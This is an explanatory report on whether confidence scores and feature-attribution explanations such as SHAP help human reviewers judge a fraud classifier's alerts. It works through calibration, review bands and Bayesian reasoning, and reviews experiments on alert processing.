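# Confidence scores and explanations as evidence for people reviewing a classifier's alerts

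## What does someone reviewing an alert see and decide?

In alert review, a person checks cases that software has flagged as possible fraud, disease, intrusion or another problem. The software is a classifier, a program that has learned from past cases with known outcomes to sort new ones into classes, here positive (fraud, say) and negative (legitimate). It gives each case a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the case is to be positive. Cases it marks as positive or possibly positive become alerts, and a reviewer judges whether each flag is right. Many review screens show the score, and many also explain which facts about the case raised or lowered it. Since the late 2010s, researchers have run experiments on students, crowd workers, fraud analysts and doctors to find out whether people judge alerts better with these aids than with the case alone.

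### From a payment to an alert

Suppose an online shop sells gift cards, which thieves like because they are easy to resell. At two in the morning, someone uses a customer's account to order €400 of them. The order comes from a new device, and the gift cards are to go to an email address the account has never used. The shop's classifier takes these facts as inputs, called features, and returns a score of 0.70. The shop has set its threshold at 0.50, and any order that scores at least that much becomes an alert, as this one does.

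*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the textbook rule for setting the threshold of a classifier that decides alone. The threshold equals the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of one false positive and one false negative. Equal costs give 0.50. If refusing an honest order cost four times as much as missing a fraud, the threshold would rise to 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. The rule assumes that the scores work as probabilities, which the shop has to check.

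Reviewers' working hours matter too. Shen and Kurshan (2020), in *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems*, describe banks whose fixed thresholds produce more alerts than their staff can handle. The banks drop the surplus alerts without review or add them to a backlog, and in bad periods the dropped alerts can amount to well over 30% of capacity. *PixSim* (2026), a simulation of fraud in instant payments, uses a threshold that produces just enough alerts to occupy five analysts, at a median of six minutes per case. The six minutes are an assumption, because no public figure was available.

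In one week the gift-card shop takes 1,000 orders, 200 of them fraudulent, and 240 orders reach the threshold. Of these, 160 are true alerts (the order really is a fraud) and 80 are false alerts on honest customers. Three measures describe this result:

- Precision is the share of alerts that are true: 160 of 240, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of all frauds that the classifier flags: 160 of 200, or 80%.
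- The false positive rate is the share of honest orders that it flags: 80 of 800, or 10%.

The other 40 frauds scored below the threshold and never reach the reviewer, so no amount of care in reviewing can recover them.

One fraud in five orders keeps the example simple, but it is far higher than the rate in most payment systems. Shen and Kurshan tested their method on 724,000 card transactions, of which 1.63% were fraudulent. At that rate, a classifier with the shop's recall and false positive rate would have a precision of about 12%, and a reviewer would spend most of the day on false alerts. Precision would be this low because the classifier would wrongly flag a tenth of the honest payments, which far outnumber the fraudulent ones.

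### The review band

The shop can reduce its reviewers' work by letting the software decide the clearer cases. Orders that score below 0.50 already go through without review. If the shop also automatically refuses every order that scores 0.90 or more, reviewers see only the orders in between, a range called the review band. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) studies a large online merchant that works this way, though some payments outside its band also go to analysts under special rules.

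A review band changes what reviewers see. Suppose that 30 of the shop's orders score 0.90, and that 29 of those are frauds. The classifier then decides 790 orders on its own and gets 749 of them right, or 95%. It leaves 210 to the reviewer, of which 131 are frauds, so a reviewer who agreed with every flag would be right 62% of the time. The rate is lower because the band collects orders with some features that suggest fraud and others that suggest a legitimate order. The accuracy a vendor quotes for all orders is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the ones the reviewer sees. For the same reason, a study that draws its cases from the whole range of scores gives participants an easier classifier to work with than most fraud analysts have.

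### The case and the score

The reviewer who opens the gift-card order has up to three layers of evidence. The bottom layer is the case's feature values and anything else the screen shows about it. At the merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, analysts see the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the internet connection, the browser and device, and the history of the card or account. Reviewers can sometimes look beyond the screen. According to Shen and Kurshan, fraud specialists at banks consult other data sources and may contact the account holder.

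On top of the case comes the confidence score. Reviewers tend to read 0.70 as "70% likely to be fraud", and that reading is sound only if the classifier has good calibration: among cases with a given score, the share of positives should equal the score. In the notation of Silva Filho and colleagues, with *f* for the classifier, *X* for a case and *Y* for its true class,

$$P(Y = + \mid f(X) = s) = s \quad \text{for every score } s.$$

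Checking this takes many cases with known outcomes. The table sorts the shop's 240 alerts by score and includes an invented, poorly calibrated classifier for comparison.

| Score | Alerts | True alerts | Share true | Share true, rival classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70 | 36 | 51% | 36% |
| 0.60 | 60 | 35 | 58% | 43% |
| 0.70 | 50 | 35 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 30 | 25 | 83% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 30 | 29 | 97% | 75% |

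The shop's own scores closely match the outcomes. The rival's scores are too high throughout, which is called overconfidence. A reviewer who trusted its score of 0.70 would expect seven frauds in ten alerts and find five. Weather forecasters made similar tables a century ago, and Silva Filho and colleagues reprint one from 1920 that covers 123 rain forecasts. It rained after 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts that put the chance of rain at 40 to 49%, so those forecasts were a little low.

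Calibration describes groups of alerts, and, as *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out, it doesn't show which individual predictions to trust. The confidence score also doesn't measure how sure the reviewer feels. This report calls that reviewer confidence, and researchers measure it by asking reviewers.

### The explanation

The top layer is an explanation of the score. In fraud work, the common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the score that is positive if the feature pushed the score towards fraud and negative if it pushed the other way. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes attributions based on Shapley values as the de facto standard. Most people know these as SHAP, after the method Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach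 to Interpreting Model Predictions*.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among players whose contributions depend on one another. In SHAP the features are the players and the score is the winnings. Let *F* be the set of all features, *S* any group of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) the classifier's average output when the calculation fixes the features in *S* at their actual values and treats the rest as unknown. The attribution of feature *i* is then

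$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the amount feature *i* adds to the output when it joins the group *S*. The fraction in front weights that amount by the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The result is the average amount *i* adds when the features enter one at a time, taken over every possible order.

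Back to the gift cards. Call the unfamiliar e-mail address A and the new device B, and suppose that no other feature matters. With neither known, the output is 0.20. This is the base value, the classifier's average score over all orders. With only A known the output is 0.50, with only B known it is 0.30, and with both it is 0.70. Two features can enter in two orders:

| Order of entry | A adds | B adds |
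|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| B, then A | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.15 |

The attributions, 0.35 and 0.15, sum to 0.50, which is the difference between the score (0.70) and the base value (0.20). The order in which the features enter matters because they reinforce each other. They add 0.30 and 0.10 separately but 0.50 together, and SHAP splits the extra 0.10 evenly between them.

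Lundberg and Lee call this exact sum local accuracy. They proved that only one additive attribution has this property and two others: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's share never shrinks when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof does not define "unknown", however. When the device is unknown, the software can substitute a fixed reference value, devices drawn at random from past orders, or devices drawn only from past orders that resemble this one in the features already known. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight such definitions, and the same score can have quite different attributions depending on which one is used.

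The sum is also hard to compute, because the number of feature groups doubles with every added feature. The fraud model in *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) had 111 features, which makes more than 10<sup>33</sup> groups. Practical versions of SHAP therefore estimate the sum from samples or use the structure of particular models, such as decision trees.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, which also gives features signed weights. The weights come from a simple linear model fitted to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the case, with the copies closest to the original counting most. This model approximates the classifier's behaviour near that one case, and its weights need not add up to the score as SHAP's do.

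The reviewer sees the explanation as a short list or bar chart of feature contributions. Jesus and colleagues showed analysts the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the suspicion of fraud and green if they lowered it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' screen shows four bars, the score's percentile among other cases, and a few automatically generated sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Because the screen shows only the top few features, the bars usually do not account for the whole score, and the reviewer has to trust the rest without seeing it.

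### The decision

The reviewer can approve the order, refuse it or, in many systems, escalate it to a senior colleague who has more time. Wrongly approving or refusing an order costs money. If the reviewer approves a fraudulent order, the merchant in the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues loses the goods, pays a surcharge to the card processor and may attract more fraud once other fraudsters hear about it. If the reviewer refuses a legitimate order, the merchant risks losing the sale and possibly the customer.

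Suppose the reviewer of the gift-card order finds in the account history that the customer bought gift cards on the same date a year ago, for another recipient. The new device is a phone, bought from the same shop last week. The reviewer approves the order, and no cardholder complains. The alert was false, so the approval was right, but it would have been a mistake if the order had been fraudulent. The outcome would also affect the classifier, since, according to *FAA Framework* (2025), the results of credit card fraud investigations usually go back into the detection system as new rules or training data.

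The measures that describe a classifier can also describe a reviewer. Among the alerts a reviewer sees, recall is the share of frauds that the reviewer stops, and the false positive rate is the share of honest orders that the reviewer refuses. When planning an experiment, Jesus and colleagues prefer these two measures and accuracy to precision, because the number of frauds in the sample is fixed in advance, whereas precision depends on how many cases the participants refuse.

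Reliance is a separate concept, meaning how often the reviewer's final decision follows the classifier. It is appropriate when the reviewer accepts correct flags and rejects wrong ones. Automation bias is the error of following a machine's output when one's own evidence should have led to a different decision. A reviewer makes this error by refusing the gift-card order because the screen shows 0.70, even though the reassuring account history is in plain view.

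### What experiments ask people to do

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) call the reviewer's task of assessing whether a positive prediction is correct "alert processing". Much research on explanations uses a different task, forward simulation, in which participants see a case and an explanation and must predict the classifier's output "regardless of the true output", as Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) put it in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. For the gift-card order, the right answer in forward simulation is "fraud", because the classifier returned that, but the right answer in alert review is "legitimate". An explanation could help a great deal with forward simulation and not at all with alert review, so success at forward simulation is not by itself evidence that an explanation helps reviewers.

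Studies also differ in who takes part and how real the work is. Doshi-Velez and Kim call an evaluation human-grounded when people perform a simplified version of a task, and application-grounded when it takes place in a real application, typically with the experts who do the job. Their third category, functionally-grounded evaluation, scores explanations by formula and involves no people. In the first experiment of a human-grounded study by Weerts and colleagues, 102 undergraduates used five features from census records to judge whether the classifier was right that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Jesus and colleagues ran an application-grounded study in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed real payments from the review band of a working system.

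Each design has drawbacks. A simplified study can recruit enough students to detect small effects, but students guessing at incomes lack an analyst's experience and reasons to care about the answer. Professionals have both but are hard to recruit, and with only three participants, one person's habits can strongly affect the overall result. Some studies combine the two approaches. Five of the 37 participants who reviewed cases for Oliveira e Silva and colleagues were professional fraud analysts, and the cases came from four public datasets and one real payment system.

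An experiment has to measure the effect of the explanation separately from that of the score. Jesus and colleagues showed participants the transaction data alone, then the data with the score, then the data with the score and an explanation. An experiment that compared only the first and last conditions could show that the score and explanation help when combined, but not whether the explanation adds anything to the score.

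## How much can a score or an explanation reveal about whether an alert is correct?

Evidence helps a reviewer tell true alerts from false ones if it turns up more often with one kind than with the other. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a number on that help. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance of fraud divided by the chance of no fraud:

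$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the share of frauds that have it divided by the share of honest orders that have it. A ratio of 3 triples the odds of fraud, a ratio of 0.5 halves them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

A reviewer can start from the odds implied by the confidence score. A calibrated score of 0.70 gives odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33, which already reflect the amount, the hour, the device and the classifier's other inputs. To adjust them, the reviewer needs evidence beyond those inputs. A calibrated score can still be uninformative. In the gift-card shop, where one order in five is a fraud, a classifier that gave every order 0.20 would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell fraudulent orders from legitimate ones.

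### When the score gives the wrong odds

The shop's rival classifier gives a score of 0.70 to alerts of which only half are true, so its reviewers start from odds of 2.33 when they should start from 1. Their odds stay 2.33 times too high whatever evidence they find next. If that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, they end at a probability of 54% instead of 33%, and refuse an order they should have approved.

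One common cause is that developers often even up the classes in the training data because frauds are rare. They either discard most of the honest cases (undersampling) or add artificial frauds that lie between real ones (SMOTE). The survey *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) explains that a classifier trained on balanced data learns the wrong base rate, so its probabilities for the rare class come out too high. The shop has four honest orders for every fraud, so balancing them by undersampling multiplies the odds of fraud by four. A score of 0.70 then corresponds to real odds of 0.58, or a 37% chance of fraud. At the 1.63% fraud rate in Shen and Kurshan's card data, the odds are multiplied by about 60, and a score of 0.70 corresponds to a less than 4% chance of fraud.

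Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured how much resampling distorts scores on five public datasets, using the average gap between scores and observed frequencies. On a dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one, undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. SMOTE added only about 0.009 across the datasets. Recalibration, which fits a correction afterwards to map scores onto observed frequencies, cut the error by up to 66%. However, *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, warns that SMOTE can do harm that is difficult to correct by recalibration. According to the SMOTE survey, moving the threshold has the same effect on which cases are flagged without changing the probabilities. A team whose reviewers will see the score therefore has little reason to resample.

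Drift is harder to deal with. Fraudsters change their methods, so scores that matched the outcomes in spring may not match them in autumn. The shop finds out late, because disputes take time to arrive, and it may never find out about the orders it refused. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proves that scores and past outcomes cannot by themselves establish the current error rate. The proof compares two cases with identical records up to today, one in which every order the software has just approved is honest and one in which every such order is a fraud. The shop cannot tell from its records which case it is in, so it has to assume some limit on how fast fraud changes. Deng combines such an assumption with random audits of orders that the software would otherwise decide alone, and these audits take up reviewers' time.

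Even a well-calibrated score can mislead if the screen shows it as a percentile, the share of cases that score lower. In the shop, 890 of 1,000 orders score below 0.70, so an order at 0.70 is at the 89th percentile. A reviewer who reads that as an 89% chance of fraud overestimates the actual 70% chance by 19 points. The gap grows as fraud becomes rarer. If 1.63% of payments are fraudulent, the top 5% by score could contain all the fraud and about two thirds of them would still be legitimate.

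The review band brings a different problem, which is that the scores in it may be too alike to matter. In a band from 0.45 to 0.55, the odds at the top are only 1.5 times the odds at the bottom, and one modest fact from the account history can outweigh the whole difference. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use a measure from decision theory that makes this exact. The value of a piece of information *V* is the result of the best decisions with it, minus the result of the best decisions without it:

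$$\Delta_V = \mathbb{E}_v\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid V=v]\Bigr] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)].$$

Here *a* is the action (approve or refuse), *s* is the truth about the order, and *u* is the payoff. The shop's band contains 210 alerts, which score from 0.50 to 0.80 and include 131 frauds. If both kinds of error cost the same, the best action at every score in the band is to refuse, so the score has no value to a reviewer with no other information. If instead refusing an honest order costs four units and missing a fraud costs one, the best policy without scores is to approve everything, at a cost of 131 units. With scores, the reviewer does better by refusing the 30 orders at 0.80, of which 25 are frauds. This lowers the cost to 126 units, a saving of less than 4%.

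### What an attribution adds

SHAP software works from the classifier and the features of the order. It doesn't telephone the cardholder, and it has no record of how this order will turn out. Guo and colleagues prove what follows for an ideal reasoner, one who knows how often every combination of features, prediction and outcome occurs. Once the features *x* and the prediction *ŷ* are fixed, the explanation *z* is fixed too, so

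$$P(Y=+ \mid x, \hat y, z) = P(Y=+ \mid x, \hat y).$$

The explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence about whether the alert is correct. By the same argument, the prediction provides no evidence either if the reasoner already has all the inputs.

No reviewer can work out unaided how a hundred or more features together bear on fraud. The score is useful because the classifier has learned this relationship from past cases. An explanation might also help by drawing attention to something in the features that the reviewer would have missed, such as a billing address that doesn't match the location of the internet connection.

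Explanations have more room to help when people do poorly without them. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments on judging texts. In one, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews and did poorly on their own. Highlighting the words that drove the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the gain may not have depended on which words were highlighted. In the other, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. Their unaided judgments already contained nearly all the information in the explanations, and the effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

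The bars may also help a fraud reviewer by showing which inputs the score rests on, because the reviewer may know something about one of those inputs that wasn't available to the classifier.

### Counting each fact once

Suppose the shop extends its review band down to 0.20 to catch some of the frauds it has been missing. An order arrives with a score of 0.30, which gives odds of 0.43. The longest bar in the explanation is for the delivery address, which the account has never used before.

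The reviewer checks the call-centre log, which is not one of the classifier's inputs, and finds a note from last week saying that the customer has moved house. Suppose that, among orders with the same features, 2% of frauds and 10% of honest orders have such a note, a likelihood ratio of 0.2. The note then lowers the odds of fraud from 0.43 to 0.09, and the probability from 30% to about 8%. Counting orders gives the same result. Of 1,000 orders with these features, 300 are frauds, 6 of them with a note, and 700 are honest, 70 of them with a note, so 6 of the 76 orders with notes are frauds.

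A second reviewer sees the bar without opening the log, recalls that new addresses are three times as common among frauds as among honest orders, and triples the odds of fraud. This counts the new address twice, because it already contributed to the score of 0.30.

| What the reviewer does | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the score as it stands | 1 | 0.43 | 30% |
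| Adds the note about the move | 0.2 | 0.09 | 8% |
| Counts the new address again | 3 | 1.29 | 56% |

Reviewers can't account for an innocent explanation by subtracting the bar from the score. In the earlier gift-card order, the unfamiliar e-mail address had a bar of 0.35 and the score was 0.70. Subtraction gives 0.35, but the classifier's output with that feature unknown was 0.30. Treating the address as unknown is also different from knowing that there is a good reason for it. The bar can show the reviewer where to look, but the reviewer still has to judge how much weight to give the note.

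A reviewer can count the same evidence twice even when an alert has no explanation. Someone who reads the case first, finds the new address suspicious and then sees a high score may treat the score as a second opinion, though both rest on the same address. Economists call this correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and two flags mean 83.1% if the errors are independent. If both flags came from the same reading of the same X-ray, the chance would still be 6.5%, and a doctor who believed it was 83.1% would be wrong by more than 75 percentage points.

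Some evidence suggests that people avoid this mistake more often when they know what the model uses. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports online experiments in which participants saw an algorithm's forecast of product demand and made their own. They tended to average the two forecasts with the same weights every time, whether or not they had valuable information that the algorithm lacked, which raised their error by 20% to 61%. Showing them which features the algorithm used cut the error by 25%. A version that steered them to adjust the algorithm's forecast only for their private information cut it by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* supports the same idea with a proof that, because people's judgments contain random error, asking them how much the algorithm should adjust for what they alone know is better than asking for their own forecast.

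These are the most encouraging results for showing reviewers what a score is based on, but they concern forecasts of quantities. The information that helped was also much less than a SHAP chart gives: it was only which features the algorithm used. A fraud reviewer might get the same benefit from a plain list of the classifier's inputs. For this purpose, the list could even be better than a chart of the top six features, because if the call-centre log is missing from the chart, the reviewer can't tell whether the classifier never had it or gave it a small weight.

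### What the top bars leave out

Since SHAP attributions and the base value add up to the score, the full chart contains the score. Few people add up bars, however, and the long ones at the top can look the same on a strong alert and on a weak one. Here are two orders from the gift-card shop:

| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Unfamiliar e-mail address | +0.35 | +0.35 |
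| New device | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Hour of the night | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Age of the account | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Past purchases | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| **Score** | **0.90** | **0.50** |

According to the shop's records, 97% of alerts like the first are fraud, compared with 51% of alerts like the second. A reviewer who reads only the top two lines sees the same two sensible reasons for suspicion in both.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, suspect that this happened in their experiment, where nine crowd workers predicted incomes with the help of SHAP charts. When the positive and negative bars nearly cancelled, the model was close to undecided. The longest bar was often marital status, which was a plausible reason for a high income but would appear whether or not the model was sure. They offer this as speculation, and they didn't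 ask participants how they had read the charts.

Selecting a few features raises a further difficulty, because the choice itself carries information. An omitted feature had only a small effect on the score. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, compare a "sophisticated" reader, who takes the selection rule into account, with a "naive" one, who takes the highlighted features at face value and guesses the rest. They prove that an ideal rule for sophisticated readers can serve naive ones arbitrarily badly. Highlighting can still work for naive readers if the designer plans for them. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with showing the same features every time. That rule chose features for what they revealed about the home, whereas a SHAP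 chart ranks them by their effect on the score.

The bars also add up whether or not the score is trustworthy, and the rival classifier's bars would add up just as exactly as those of the shop's own classifier.

### When a reviewer and a classifier together beat either alone

Guo and Spiess cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. In the framework of Amin and colleagues, the benefit of AI help equals the value of the information that is new to the person, minus a penalty for using it badly. Help can therefore fail because it adds little new information or because the person uses it badly. Someone who combined everything perfectly would have no penalty, so the help could not make them do worse.

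To see how the two terms trade off, they model a person who makes one mistake, correlation neglect. The person and the AI each draw on a set of clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If λ is below one half, AI help always improves the person's estimates, even with the double counting. Above one half, it helps only if

$$\tau_A > (\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\lambda - 1),$$

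where τ stands for precision (one divided by the variance) and the subscripts mark the AI's information, the prior knowledge about the case and the person's own information. A strong enough AI, on the other hand, does better without the person. Let the prior and the person's information be equally precise, with an overlap of two thirds. The pair then beats both the person and the AI only while the AI's precision is between about 0.67 and 1.11 times the person's. With an overlap of three quarters or more, it never does. These figures come from a model of estimating a quantity with bell-shaped errors, so nobody should apply them directly to a fraud desk. The direction matters more: a reviewer who mostly rereads the classifier's inputs has little to contribute and much to count twice.

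Extra information helps a reviewer only if it adds to what the classifier's inputs already provide. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, half of 72 crowd workers used a model that lacked the most important feature, marital status, and were told so. They could see the feature, but this extra information made no significant difference to the overall accuracy of their final answers. Leaving the feature out had lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so the information was worth about one percentage point. The note about the house move, by contrast, changes the odds fivefold.

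It is not enough either for both the classifier and the reviewer to be well calibrated. In the invented set of 125 orders below, each gives perfectly calibrated probabilities of fraud, so 90% of the orders each rates 0.9 are frauds, as are 40% of those each rates 0.4.

| Orders | Classifier | Reviewer | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.9 | 0.9 | all frauds |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | all honest |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.9 | all honest |
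| 15 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 frauds, 5 honest |

Alone, the reviewer and the classifier are each right on 105 of the 125 orders, or 84%. If they average their probabilities, or follow whichever is further from 0.5, they are right on 95, or 76%. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into a yes or no will, in some setting, do worse than the worst member of the team, unless it always follows the same member. The one exception is that a member who is certain and calibrated can safely overrule the other. A reviewer who has just heard the cardholder confirm the order is close to that position.

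The other solution is to learn how the reviewer's judgments and the scores together relate to outcomes. Someone who had studied the past disagreements in the table would approve every order on which the two differ, and would be right on 115 of 125 (92%). This requires a record of the reviewer's judgment, the score and the outcome for each order.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, used data of this kind to build a different explanation. They recruited 421 people online to estimate house prices, first alone and then with a model's estimate. Two of the six features had meaningless names and scales, so the model could use them and the participants could not. The model's estimate alone cut the participants' average error by 5.96 percentage points, and with a standard SHAP explanation added, the reduction was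 5.88 points. When the screen also highlighted the features that gave the model information missing from people's unaided guesses, the reduction was 6.94 points. The extra gain was only about one point, although the researchers had designed the task so that the model would have something to add.

In the best fact-checking policy that Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found, the AI decided the cases in which it was confident, and people decided the uncertain ones with the AI's prediction in view. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing up the cases, and showing people the prediction added a negligible amount. A fraud team with a review band has already made that division, and its reviewers receive the alerts for which the score is least informative.

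## What do reviewers say they rely on?

A reviewer asked to explain a decision on the gift-card order might cite the new device, the score of 0.70 or the long bar beside the e-mail address. If people can report such reasons accurately, asking them is the easiest way to find out how they weigh a score against an explanation. Weerts and colleagues collected written reasons from students in two experiments and also measured whether SHAP explanations improved the students' decisions.

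The researchers thought SHAP explanations might help reviewers in two ways. Reviewers could discount an alert if the classifier's reasoning seemed odd, and a long bar in the chart could draw their attention to a fact they would otherwise have missed. The researchers expected both benefits to depend on how reasonable the explanation was, and they included that condition in their hypotheses about accuracy, speed and mental effort.

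### Income alerts with and without SHAP

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates taking an introductory machine learning course did the income task, which used five census features. The classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Every alert showed its feature values, its confidence score and the base value, and half of the screens also showed a SHAP chart.

Each student judged ten alerts twice, first without the chart and then with it. They were right 59% of the time without it and 61% with it, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.346). The researchers set the significance threshold at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 to keep the overall risk of a false finding at 5% across their several tests.

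A result like this can mean that SHAP had no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. To tell these apart, the researchers used an equivalence test to check whether they could reject a difference in accuracy of at least five percentage points. They rejected both a gain and a loss of that size (p < 0.001 for each). The students were only about 60% accurate, so the task was not too easy for SHAP to help.

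The students didn't necessarily ignore the charts, though. The researchers compared the answers with McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that changed. If *b* answers change from wrong to right and *c* from right to wrong, the usual version of the test statistic is

$$\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}.$$

The published value is 0.890, from 978 pairs of answers. Together with the equivalence test, it is consistent with about 74 answers changing for the better and 62 for the worse, though these counts are reconstructed and do not appear in the paper. If they are right, about one answer in seven changed, with nearly as many getting worse as getting better. SHAP may not have caused all of the changes. People sometimes change their minds when they see a case again, and no students saw the alerts twice without a chart for comparison.

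The equivalence result is also less firm than its p-values indicate. The test treats the 978 pairs as independent, but they came from 102 students who all judged the same ten alerts. If the correlation between changes made by the same student were just 0.1, the standard error would grow by about a third, and the result would pass at the usual 0.05 threshold but not at 0.005. Ten alerts are also a small sample of those a classifier can produce.

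The researchers measured mental effort in a separate round, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average rating was 4.74 without SHAP and 4.81 with it, and a second equivalence test ruled out a difference of half a point. This comparison is weaker than the one for accuracy. Every student saw five alerts without charts and then five different alerts with charts, so any effect of SHAP can't be separated from the effects of order and case difficulty. The researchers also dropped two of the five SHAP alerts because students had found them significantly easier. Dropping easy alerts only from the SHAP set can make SHAP appear to take more effort than it did.

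### What the groups wrote afterwards

After the tasks, the students discussed their results in small groups and wrote reports. Each group had to say whether and how it would have been possible to tell the true alerts from the false ones. The researchers labelled each piece of evidence that the groups had used in 22 reports. They found ten types of evidence and sorted them into four categories: feature values, the confidence score, SHAP values and similar cases.

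Feature values were the main evidence, and the score came second. The groups used SHAP in three ways.

Reviewers often took an explanation that made sense to them as confirmation that the classifier was right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because false alerts can have sensible explanations too. If an honest customer ordered gift cards at two in the morning from a new phone, the chart explaining the alert would show good reasons for suspicion.

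When an explanation seemed wrong, the groups typically adjusted the score. One group noticed that a rather low score was "mainly brought down by having a positive capital gain which is quite counter-intuitive", and treated the alert as stronger than its score indicated. The researchers had hoped for this kind of reasoning, and it works when the reviewer knows better than the classifier. But the group had only general knowledge, while the classifier had learned its pattern from the census records, and either could have been right about capital gains. Even if the group was right, it could not have found the corrected score by removing the capital-gain bar because, as with the gift-card order, features interact and SHAP divides their joint effect among them.

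In rare cases, a group changed its initial belief because of the explanation.

Some reports also cited the true class of a similar case. The researchers developed that idea in a separate paper, *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019), which describes a display of similar past cases that they tried out in think-aloud sessions at a bank.

Weerts and colleagues conclude that, apart from the feature values, the score was the students' main source of evidence. This worries them because raw scores are often poorly calibrated. The worry is justified if the score changed what the students decided, but the experiment cannot show that it did. Every screen in every condition included the score, so they never measured what students decided without it. The classifier also computes the score from the feature values, so both will often support the same decision.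 A student who had decided from education and occupation alone could still truthfully mention that the score supported the decision.

The assignment makes the reports harder to interpret. It asked groups to explain how someone could have spotted a false alert, so they described good evidence, which may differ from the evidence they had used an hour earlier. The researchers stress that the students wrote in hindsight and that the reports may not reflect what they did during the task. The 102 students produced 22 reports, so each report represents four or five people, and one persuasive member could have supplied most of the reasons.

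### Reasons written on the spot

The second experiment avoided some of these problems. Its 57 participants were mainly graduate and PhD students in computer science or data science who already knew the basics of SHAP. The classifier used 13 features to predict whether pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools would reach the pass mark in mathematics. In a crossover design, all participants judged two sets of alerts, A and B. One group saw SHAP charts only with set A and the other only with set B, so everyone worked both with and without charts but nobody judged the same alert twice. After each alert, participants wrote down why they thought it was true or false.

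Beforehand, 20 other students had looked at the cases and marked which feature values they thought made the positive class more or less likely. The researchers correlated these marks with the SHAP values to get an agreement score for each alert, which is high if the classifier's reasons match people's intuition. They then modelled the probability *q* of a right answer as

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \beta_0 + 0.12\,S - 7.17\,A + 0.70\,S A + u + w.$$

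Here *S* is 1 if the participant saw the SHAP chart and 0 otherwise, *A* is the agreement score, and *u* and *w* allow for differences between participants and between alerts. None of the three estimates passed the 0.005 threshold.

The estimate for SHAP is 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.71 to 0.96. For a participant who would be right 60% of the time without SHAP on alerts where agreement is zero, the estimate implies 63% with SHAP, and the interval allows anything from 42% to 80%. The experiment on school grades therefore found no benefit, but it can't rule out a large benefit or a large harm, whereas the income experiment could for its ten alerts. The results also didn't support the hypothesis that SHAP helps more when the explanation is reasonable (estimate 0.70, interval from −1.98 to 3.38, p = 0.61). SHAP had no significant effect on mental effort. The researchers drew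 no conclusion about speed because the data violated the assumptions of the statistical model.

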